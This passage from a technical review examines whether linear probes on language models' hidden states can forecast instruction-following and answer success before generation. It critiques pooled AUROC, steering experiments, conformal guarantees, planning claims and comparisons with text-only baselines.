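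A probe that only recognizes instruction types would drop to chance, but so would a probe if each type had its own genuine signal of success pointing in a different direction. Heo and colleagues prefer the second explanation. To test this, one could train on all five types as before, test on new tasks, and compute the AUROC separately for each type. A probe that only recognizes types would score about 0.5 on each. This would take little work because they have published their data and code.

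Heo and colleagues plot the hidden states of prompts with three kinds of keyword rule, using the two directions along which the states vary most, and the successes and failures form visibly separate groups. But if the three rules have different pass rates, this separation could reflect which rule a prompt contains rather than whether the model will follow it.

A probe could almost certainly recognize the type. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B at the last input token on 750 questions from three benchmarks, each representing a different kind of reasoning. At the 32nd of the model's 40 layers, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting the benchmark's style and layout. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed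 the benchmark's identity from the hidden states, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because benchmark and kind of reasoning matched exactly and removing one also removed the other. The experiment is still a useful warning that a probe at this position can easily separate prompts by their source or format.

A probe that recognizes instruction types is somewhat useful. For example, a system could use it to send every request for an exact number of keywords to a stronger model. But the system could do this without access to hidden states, using only a record of past pass rates and a way to identify the instruction.

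### Pooled scores and choices within one request

The same doubt applies to choosing among wordings of one request. If a probe scores three wordings of the sleep prompt at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, a service would send the first, but a high overall AUROC doesn't imply that these small differences are meaningful.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the algebra for a related problem, the prediction of whether an attempt at a mathematics question will succeed. Sort the pairs of one success and one failure by whether both come from the same group, such as one question, one instruction type or one set of cousins. Then

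AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both members come from the same group. A predictor that gives every member of a group the same score gets exactly 0.5 within groups, but its pooled AUROC can be almost anything, depending on how much the groups differ and how small λ is.

In IFEval-simple, λ is at most one fifth. If all five types had the same pass rate, a fifth of the failures compared with each success would be of the same type, and unequal pass rates lower that share. Going from random to perfect ranking within types would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.1. λ is much smaller for the cousin prompts. A failed prompt in IFEval++ has at most nine successful cousins, while Qwen3-8B has more than 4,500 successes in the whole benchmark, so fewer than one pair in 500 compares two wordings of the same request. Going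 from ranking all of those pairs backwards to ranking them all correctly would raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.002.

Researchers who have computed both figures in neighbouring fields found large gaps between them:

- Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts, from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens the pooled AUROC was 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496.
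- *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) covers models that carry out tasks over many steps. Predictors that watched the early steps had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752 but only 0.498 to 0.542 within a task. A predictor that knew how hard each task was, and saw nothing of the run, reached 0.945 pooled and 0.5 within.
- *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests measures of how sure a model is of its tokens. One of them had an AUROC of 0.799 pooled and 0.583 among answers to the same question. On average, 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

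These studies are an imperfect parallel to instruction following because each group consists of repeated attempts at one prompt. Those attempts have identical hidden states before generation, so no forecast from the prompt could tell them apart. Two cousins, or two keyword prompts with different tasks, have different hidden states, so a probe could in principle rank them correctly. The low scores above are no reason to think it can't, but they do show that a pooled AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 is possible with no ability to rank attempts within a group.

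Bulut recommends that researchers either report the score within groups or compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the question. In one preregistered test with two small models, such a baseline reached an AUROC of 0.83 using the problem's difficulty level, its topic, a few counts of characters and symbols, and which model was answering. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85 (confidence interval for the difference: −0.05 to +0.17). The test was small and could have missed a moderate effect. For instruction following, the natural baseline uses the instruction type and its settings.

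### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, along which its predicted chance of success rises fastest. If this direction has something to do with how the model follows instructions, pushing the hidden state along it should produce more successes. In the simplest form, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + α · w,

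where w is the direction and α sets how hard to push. Heo and colleagues compared such changes with pushes in random directions.

| Model | Success rate, unchanged | Success rate, pushed along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.74 |

On 500 prompts, these gains amount to 10, 20, 30 and 15 additional successes. Random directions lowered the two LLaMA models' success rates to 0.55 and 0.54. Response quality stayed about the same while compliance rose.

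The result is some evidence against the idea that the probe only recognizes instruction types. If the direction only separated keyword prompts from placeholder prompts, there would be no obvious reason for steering along it to make a model follow instructions more often. However, the gains are small, and Heo and colleagues fitted the direction on the full dataset, including the prompts they used to measure the improvement. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to those prompts. Fitting the direction on the 70 training tasks and steering on the other 30 would have avoided this problem.

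The comparison with random directions is also weaker than the averages suggest. For LLaMA-2-chat-13B, the success rate under random pushes averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the chosen direction's 0.65 is less than one standard deviation above that average. A stricter check would count how many random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, as Sahoo and colleagues did for their reasoning probe. Pushing along its direction restored accuracy in 40.0% of cases, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The p-value was 0.286, which by their formula means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

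Even a large steering effect would be little evidence that a direction can predict which prompts a model will fail on. Steering along it might make the model attend more closely to the constraints in every prompt by the same amount, even if the natural differences between prompts along that direction were unrelated to which ones fail.

### Wording, difficulty and familiarity

Heo and colleagues also tried to find out what their direction represents. They varied the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction and the phrasing of the prompt, and found that the direction was most closely related to phrasing. They see this as one reason that models sometimes break clear, simple instructions and that rewording a prompt can help even when its content stays nearly the same.

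This part of the paper is the most relevant for choosing among wordings, but it has the least data. It covers 20 prompts of a single instruction type, tested on two models. Because the type stays the same, if the direction is sensitive to changes of wording here, it must encode something besides the type.

But changing the wording shifts a hidden state somewhat along almost any direction. Using the probe to select prompts requires evidence that the wording with the higher score passes more often, and 20 prompts are too few to show this across the many kinds of rules that users set. The weak link to difficulty is also strange for a predictor of success, because a probe whose score hardly changes when a constraint gets harder would miss a common cause of failure. Perhaps the harder versions in this small sample did not fail much more often, which would explain the weak link.

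### Attempts to find a direction that works across types

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested whether a general signal of compliance exists. Some of their nine tasks were close to IFEval's, such as word counts, JSON format and forbidden words. Others concerned meaning or style, such as writing on a given topic, with a given sentiment or in a formal register. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each task, they trained a specialist probe to tell compliant responses from non-compliant ones, and they also trained a general probe on all nine tasks together.

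Rocchetti and Ferrara collected texts in advance, from four language models and from existing datasets, and had each model process a prompt with one of these texts as the response instead of generating its own. They created failures by pairing a correct response to one version of a prompt with a different version. For instance, a correct 20-word sentence became a failure when paired with a request for five words. Half of the responses in every task complied, so recognizing the task could not help a probe predict compliance.

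The general probe's accuracy averaged 0.68 on Gemma, 0.72 on Llama and 0.63 on Qwen, against 0.5 for guessing. Most of the specialist probes did better, and the one for character counts averaged 0.82 to 0.84. These averages include weak layers and positions, so they understate the accuracy of the best probes, but the general probe's best scores were also below the specialists'. Specialists mostly did poorly on tasks other than their own, with some exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and forbidden words. The researchers conclude that models follow instructions by combining many separate skills, which fits the failure to transfer that Heo and colleagues found.

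Their probes' accuracy was about 0.5 between the end of the prompt and the start of the response, and rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 once the response was under way. They take this as a sign that models monitor their compliance while writing and do not plan it, a conclusion that would matter more for forecasting than their first. But the low early accuracy was almost inevitable, because the hidden state before the response depends only on the prompt. The same kinds of prompt came with both compliant and swapped-in responses, so nothing in the prompt could indicate which would follow. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model's hidden states predict its own success, and it doesn't contradict the probes that seem to do so. It is better evidence about the later positions, where the probes detect whether text the model has already read meets a requirement.

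Steering might also reveal a general direction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), a study of how models express values, identifies a "compliance channel" that makes a model's output conform more closely to the prompt. Strengthening this channel on IFEval constraints lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30.3% to 15.2% at the lower of two strengths, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 20.9% to 9.2%. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly, from 28.5% to 30.4% at the higher strength, mostly on keywords and length, while its accuracy on punctuation declined. Because the channel came from prompts about values, these results don't rule out a general direction found from instruction data, but they make it less likely that models have a single mechanism for following all instructions.

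*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tests probes for a different kind of success, whether a response is correct, on five models that include Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Linear probes on raw hidden states did well on the kind of data they were trained on, even with few labels, but probes on more structured features transferred better when the benchmark changed. The use of raw hidden states may therefore be part of why instruction-following probes transfer poorly, though nobody has yet shown whether probes on other features would transfer from keyword rules to, say, length limits.

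Probes for reasoning show some transfer between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and inserts them while the model answers the same question directly. A probe then predicts which of these states will lead the model to the right answer. On types of task missing from the training data, the mean AUROC was 0.65 for one model and 0.62 for the other. That is well below a useful level but higher than the 0.50 to 0.56 for new types of instruction. The prediction was easier in one respect, because the probe used states from reasoning the model had already written, which are not available for a forecast before generation.

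## Warning of format failures before the first token

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built a system that makes a forecast only when its probe's confidence is high enough, and otherwise lets the model answer as usual. This is enough for some uses, which don't need a predictor to rank every prompt.

The test on formats used questions from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer either in exactly three numbered bullet points or in JSON with required fields, such as a short answer and a list of entities. A linear probe was trained on the hidden state of the last input token, taken from the 18th of the model's 32 layers, to predict whether the response would keep to the format.

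They report results separately for each format and each collection, so all the prompts behind a given result require the same format. A probe therefore can't do well just by recognizing the type of instruction, as one could in Heo and colleagues' tests on new tasks. It has to identify the questions on which the model will fail to follow that format.

### Setting the threshold

The probe gives a probability of success and a probability of failure, which add up to 1. Its forecast is the more probable outcome, and its confidence is that outcome's probability. Ashok and May run the trained probe on held-out prompts and compute, for each possible threshold q,

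A(q) = (correct forecasts with confidence of at least q) / (all forecasts with confidence of at least q).

The threshold is the lowest q for which A(q) is at least 0.9. On a new prompt, the system issues the forecast if the probe's confidence is at least q. Otherwise it defers, and the model generates its response without a forecast. If A(q) is below 0.9 for every q, the system defers on every prompt.

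Suppose there are 1,000 held-out prompts with these results.

| Threshold | Forecasts made | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 328 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 90% |

Of these three thresholds, only 0.9 qualifies. At that threshold, the system makes a forecast on 8% of prompts (its coverage), and 90% of those forecasts match what the model goes on to do (its agreement). Raising the required agreement usually lowers coverage, and a system with 90% agreement may be useless if it almost never makes a forecast.

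### The guarantee and its assumption

Ashok and May describe their error rate as provably limited, with a proof based on conformal prediction, a general method for limiting a classifier's error rate. In its standard form, each held-out prompt gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the actual outcome, so a high score means a bad forecast. With 99 held-out prompts and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new prompt, the method keeps every outcome that scores no higher than the cut-off, which can be success, failure, both or neither.

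The guarantee assumes that the new prompt and the held-out prompts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. This is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the method keeps the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

Many ordinary changes break the assumption, such as users asking about other subjects, a developer rewording the format instruction or asking for four bullet points, or an updated model failing less often. The held-out scores then no longer show how the probe will perform. Ashok and May tested one such change on multiple-choice and sentiment questions. Their probe predicted the model's eventual answer, and a confident forecast replaced the written reasoning. With training data from the same dataset, this reduced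 computation by an average of 65% across 27 datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. With training and calibration on other datasets for the same task, it reduced computation by an average of 81% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The two averages cover different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a probe can make more forecasts on unfamiliar data while being less reliable.

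Even with exchangeable prompts, the guarantee applies to all prompts together, so it doesn't limit the error rate among those where the method keeps a single outcome. Suppose the method keeps both outcomes for 800 of 1,000 prompts, where it can't be wrong, and a single outcome for the other 200. If 100 of those 200 are wrong, the method has still kept the true outcome for 90% of all prompts, but only half of its single-outcome forecasts are right.

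The threshold rule that Ashok and May use targets the accuracy of definite forecasts, but the standard proof doesn't cover it. It also tends to overstate that accuracy somewhat, because a search over many thresholds can pick one that reached 90% by luck. With 80 forecasts above the threshold, as in the table, the standard error of the measured agreement is about 3 percentage points.

### Results for the two formats

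On JSON, agreement was at least 84% where the system made forecasts, below the 90% target. The system made forecasts for just over 8% of prompts in two of the collections and deferred on every prompt in the third. Ashok and May chart the bullet-point results without giving the figures, and say that JSON failures were harder to predict than bullet-point failures.

The same method covered far more prompts for some other behaviours.

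| What the probe predicts | Coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses a possibly malicious request | 83% | over 90% |
| Whether it declines a possibly unanswerable question | 44% and 15% on two datasets | over 90% |
| Whether it breaks the JSON format | just over 8% on two datasets, 0% on a third | at least 84% |
| Whether it gives a low-confidence answer | typically about 4% | described as high |

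The difference probably arises because a refusal depends mostly on the user's request, which the model has fully processed by the last input token, while a missing JSON field may result from something that happens during generation. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* also reports that an early warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. In jailbreaking, a prompt gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent.

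### Rare warnings and overall ranking

A predictor can give reliable warnings despite a poor AUROC. For example, if a model fails on 500 of 1,000 prompts, a predictor might flag 80 prompts, 72 of them correctly, and give all the others the same score. Its warnings would be right 90% of the time, but its AUROC would be only about 0.56.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 72 | 428 |
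| Successes | 8 | 492 |

Of the 250,000 pairs of a success and a failure, the predictor ranks 35,424 correctly and 3,424 wrongly, and the other 211,152 are ties. Its AUROC is only 0.56, about the same as for Qwen3-8B's verbalized confidence in the IFEval++ experiment. But 90% of its 80 warnings are correct, so a service could reasonably send those prompts straight to a more expensive model. A program would have to catch the 428 failures it misses after generation, which is easy for JSON. The benefit of the early warning is that it avoids generating 72 unusable responses.

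As with the IFEval++ probe, a smaller share of the warnings would be correct if failures were rarer. If 12% of prompts failed, 55% of the warnings would be correct.

Agreement also counts forecasts of success and failure together. If 70 of 80 forecasts predict success, all correctly, and the other 10 predict failure but only 2 are correct, agreement is 90% even though four in five warnings are false. A warning system's threshold would be better set using the failure forecasts alone.

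### Output length, training data and layer

Ashok and May conclude that their probes do worse when the model's output is long, but the correlation between agreement and output length was only −0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. The correlation with input length was practically zero. These figures are weak evidence that long responses are hard to predict.

Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough for high agreement. The IFEval++ probe used 400 and Heo and colleagues' probes used 350, so more data might have helped them a little. Probes on early layers did poorly, and whether middle or late layers did better depended on the task and dataset. When Ashok and May compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes on the larger models were consistently more accurate.

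They also tested the probe at earlier positions in the prompt on one set of multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first quarter of the question and jumped near the final tokens. But the probe was slightly more confident at the early positions, so a system that made forecasts there would often be confidently wrong.

### Information about the response before it exists

The simplest reason that a hidden state could predict a format failure is that the model uses the state at the last input token to compute the first token of its response. If the first response token is not an opening brace, the response has probably already failed as JSON. A probe could detect this even if the state held no information about later tokens. This explanation works less well for the number of bullet points, since a list of three and a list of five can start with the same token.

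Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind IFEval++, proposed a more ambitious explanation in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They hypothesized that a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt encode properties of the whole upcoming response, and they tested six properties that the first token doesn't reveal.

| Kind of property | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
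| Structure | The response's length in tokens |
| Structure | The number of steps in a mathematics solution |
| Content | Which animal appears in a story's next sentence |
| Content | Which multiple-choice answer follows an explanation |
| Behaviour | Whether the chosen answer is correct |
| Behaviour | Whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the facts |

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The study covered four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and the base versions of those models. On the chat models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones, and the probes predicted the other four properties better than chance. The probes still worked, though less well, when the questions came from a different dataset for the same task. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models were much less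 accurate than the probes.

Length matters most for instruction following, because a probe that predicts a 340-word response from the hidden state also predicts that the model will fail an instruction to write "at least 400 words". But the prompts in this test were general requests, and some kinds of request call for longer answers than others. A probe could therefore predict much of the variation in length from the kind of request, even if the hidden state doesn't encode a planned length.

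Dong and colleagues count successful prediction of this kind as planning. They add that they have not shown whether the information affects what the model writes.

### Testing for a plan by intervention

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to this use of the word "planning". A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need to plan. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model both to produce it and to write a suitable lead-up to it.

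They repeated the animal experiment, and a probe on Llama-3-8B again predicted the animal well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 for four possible animals. They then replaced the last input token's hidden states at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states had contained the choice of animal, the model should have switched to that other animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

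The result shows that a hidden state can predict an outcome without determining it. It doesn't rule out a plan altogether, because the intervention left the prompt's other hidden states unchanged, and the model could have used information stored there.

Hanna and Ameisen did find planning in simpler tasks. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must already represent the noun when it picks the article. Suppressing the internal features for the planned noun made Qwen3 models less likely to write "an" where it was needed, and strengthening them corrected many errors. These interventions had similar effects on the choice between "is" and "are", but little effect on the choice between the Spanish articles "el" and "la". In rhyming couplets, the larger models could be pushed towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it were no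 better suited to the new rhyme. They conclude that models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector to the hidden state of a single token, usually the last word of a couplet's first line. This changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words leading up to it. In question answering, a similar change at the end of the question altered both the answer and the article before it. They call such planning universal, but they too found that rhymes and answers depended on different parts of the model. Their vectors, fitted to each pair of rhymes, may simply have been more effective than the features Hanna and Ameisen adjusted.

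But the position of the change matters. Changing the state at the last word of a line may work because the model refers back to that word when it needs a rhyme, much as if someone had edited the prompt. Ma and Rui (2026) therefore compared that word with the line break after it in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of completions, while the 13 other models did so in at most 7%. Most of those 13 did respond to a replacement at the last word of the line.

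Like the line break, the last input token of a chat prompt comes after the content that matters. A model can refer back to "exactly three bullet points" at every step of its response, so it doesn't have to store a plan at the end of the prompt. If planning, where it exists, works differently from task to task, that would also help explain why probes fail on new types of instruction.

A warning can be useful even if the hidden state doesn't cause the failure, because the forecast can still be accurate. One could test whether the model has a plan for the format by taking a question that produced three bullet points and another that produced five, and swapping their hidden states at the last input token. If the number of bullet points changed with the swap, the state would contain something like a plan. If it didn't, the probe might only be detecting features of the question, which a classifier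 could perhaps detect from the text of the prompt.

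## Probes against predictors that read only the text of the prompt

A model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they contain no information that the text lacks. With enough examples, a classifier that read only the text could learn which prompts a given model fails on and match any probe. But researchers usually have a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and with so few, a likely failure may be much easier to detect from hidden states than from the text. The comparison matters in practice because users of closed models can't access hidden states.

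Almost no studies of instruction following compare probes with predictors that read only the text of the prompt. Dong and colleagues compared their IFEval++ probe with perplexity and stated confidence, but not with a classifier trained on the wording of the prompts. The closest evidence comes from trivia, mathematics and code, where success means a correct answer. This evidence is indirect, since a model may get a birth year wrong for reasons unrelated to why it exceeds a word limit.

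### P(IK) and the difficulty of a question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, they sampled 30 answers from a model and used the share of correct answers as the target. They then added a small extra output to the model that gives a probability at the last token of the question.

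P(IK) differs from a linear probe because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output. P(IK) therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about its answers, which may be more than a probe could find in its original hidden states. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, got these AUROCs.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
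|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) transferred well from trivia to arithmetic but poorly to the passages. It also changed with material in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came before the question, although the training questions had no such articles.

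Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. They tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, and 41% on the 826 that only B answered correctly. B's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only B answered correctly, by a similar margin.

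They also trained each model to predict the other's success. This is a good text-only comparison because the predicting model has access only to the question, not to the other model's internal states.

| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B had an advantage of 0.026 when predicting its own success, and model A had none. Most of the AUROC of about 0.86 therefore came from information that another capable model could also get from the question. The two models were similar in size and ability, so many of the same questions were probably hard for both. The advantage might be larger between less similar models.

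### A direction from trivia against text classifiers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left their models unchanged and compared a probe directly with classifiers that read the text. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state at the last input token for questions the model answered correctly, μ₁, and for those it answered wrongly, μ₀. The direction and the score are

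w = μ₁ − μ₀,

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2.

The score is the distance of h from the midpoint, measured along the line that joins the two averages. For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (0, −3). Then w = μ₁ − μ₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (1.5, −1). A new question with h = (2.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 2), so its score is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2, which is on the "correct" side.

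For the text classifiers, a separate OpenAI embedding model turned each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on those numbers to predict each model's success. Decision trees can learn patterns that logistic regression would miss because it relies on a weighted sum. For verbalized confidence, the researchers asked the model for a percentage.

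The probe and the text classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA, then tested on different TriviaQA questions and on five other datasets. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, decision trees | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
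| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On familiar questions, logistic regression on the text did slightly better than the probe, and the decision trees beat the probe on all six models. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was a partial exception, because its probe (0.826) beat logistic regression (0.759) but not the trees (0.853).

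On new factual questions the probe was usually ahead, often by a wide margin. A text classifier can learn which trivia topics a model handles well, but this helps little in judging whether the model can place Hungerford in the right country. The hidden state may reflect whether the model recognizes the name. Consistent with this, the probe tended to give especially low scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know". The probe's lead had exceptions. On arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

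Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal that is missing from the text's general meaning. But the choice of classifier could explain part of the gap. The more flexible of the two text classifiers did better on TriviaQA and worse on most new data, and the probe is simpler than both. Applying the probe's method, a difference of averages, to the text embeddings would have shown how much of its lead comes from its simplicity.

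All methods failed on GSM8K. The models were told to answer immediately, without working through the steps, and they solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. When the researchers calculated the direction from GSM8K, the accuracy of a classifier based on that direction rose from about 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.67. So the hidden states contained some information about success on these problems that the direction learned from trivia did not capture. Heo and colleagues' probes similarly did poorly on new types of instruction.

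The probe did well when trained on only 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched its result from more than 48,000. Text classifiers may need many more examples, which would favour hidden states in studies as small as the one on IFEval++, which had 400 training prompts. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues varied the amount of training data only for the probe.

### Word counts and length in mathematics and code

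*LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares logistic-regression probes with two simpler predictors that use only the prompt's text, on mathematics and programming problems. One uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare across prompts. The other uses only the prompt's length in words. The paper selects the probe's layer and token position on separate validation problems, which avoids the upward bias in the IFEval++ result.

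| Model and problems | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, code | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

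MATH, a set of competition problems, gives the most reliable comparison because it has 5,000 test problems. The probe beats word counts by about 0.07 on it. On code, with 341 test problems, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Word counts are also a weak baseline, because they ignore word order and can't relate one word to another. A strong text classifier like those in *No Answer Needed* might have matched the probe on MATH.

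The study also tested whether the probes only detect how hard a problem is for people. It used problems from the AMC, a series of American school competitions, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the probe predicted failures better than these ratings did. This is some evidence that the probe detects something specific to the model, though a text classifier trained on the model's own results could also have beaten the ratings.

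The probes helped choose which of five models should solve each MATH problem. At the best-balanced setting, they reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56. A method that used text embeddings reached 92.0% but cost $38.60, because it sent 94% of the problems to the most expensive model. The setting was picked from the test results, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are, but the difference in cost is large.

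### Forecasts when the model reasons first

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A forecast based on the hidden state at the last input token is made before this reasoning begins, so it can't reflect mistakes or good ideas that arise along the way.

Users can set GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that the probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The average covers MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME, a harder competition. The results for individual benchmarks, which also include AMC, show a different pattern.

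| Problems | Number tested | AUROC, low effort | AUROC, high effort | Solved, low effort | Solved, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 86.6% | 92.0% |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.691 | 60.3% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 40.0% | 93.3% |

The quoted rise in accuracy is for MATH alone, where the AUROC didn't fall. About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME. The model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems at high effort, so the AUROC of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.21 and is almost uninformative. The study reports that a small neural network recovered much of the loss, with an average of 0.76 at high effort. But that average depends on how the network ranked the same two failures, and the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

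The fall on AMC is better evidence because it involves nearly 3,000 problems, but even there the hidden state may not have lost any information. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and a predictor can only tell the two kinds apart.

| | Easy solved | Hard solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 95 | 30 | 0.85 |
| High effort | 97 | 90 | 0.64 |

The predictor has the same information in both rows, but it does worse at high effort because reasoning has removed most of the predictable failures, and those that remain are spread more evenly. The score for predicting from word counts also fell on AMC, from 0.69 to 0.63. The probe had fewer failures to learn from at high effort, probably about 100 among its 640 training problems, compared with about 250 at low effort.

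Turning on a model's built-in thinking changes which instruction-following prompts it fails more than how many it fails. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

Qwen3-8B followed 5.2% of prompts only with thinking and 6.5% only without it. A predictor that perfectly identified which prompts this model follows without thinking would have an AUROC of only about 0.84 on its results with thinking. For Qwen3-1.7B, where more prompts changed, the figure is about 0.79. A probe or a table of pass rates therefore needs training data from the mode the model will run in.

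The changes depend on the type of instruction. Senthil Kumar groups IFEval's 25 types by how thinking affected them.

| Group | Examples | Average change with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word counts, letter counts, placeholders | +5.3 points |
| Precision (9 types) | All capitals, no commas, exact ending | −8.5 points |
| Neutral (11 types) | JSON, forbidden words, number of bullet points | +0.6 points |

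Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so those results can't confirm the pattern. But the first two groups also changed in the same directions in all four models of Tencent's Hunyuan family. Part of the loss on precision comes from length, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

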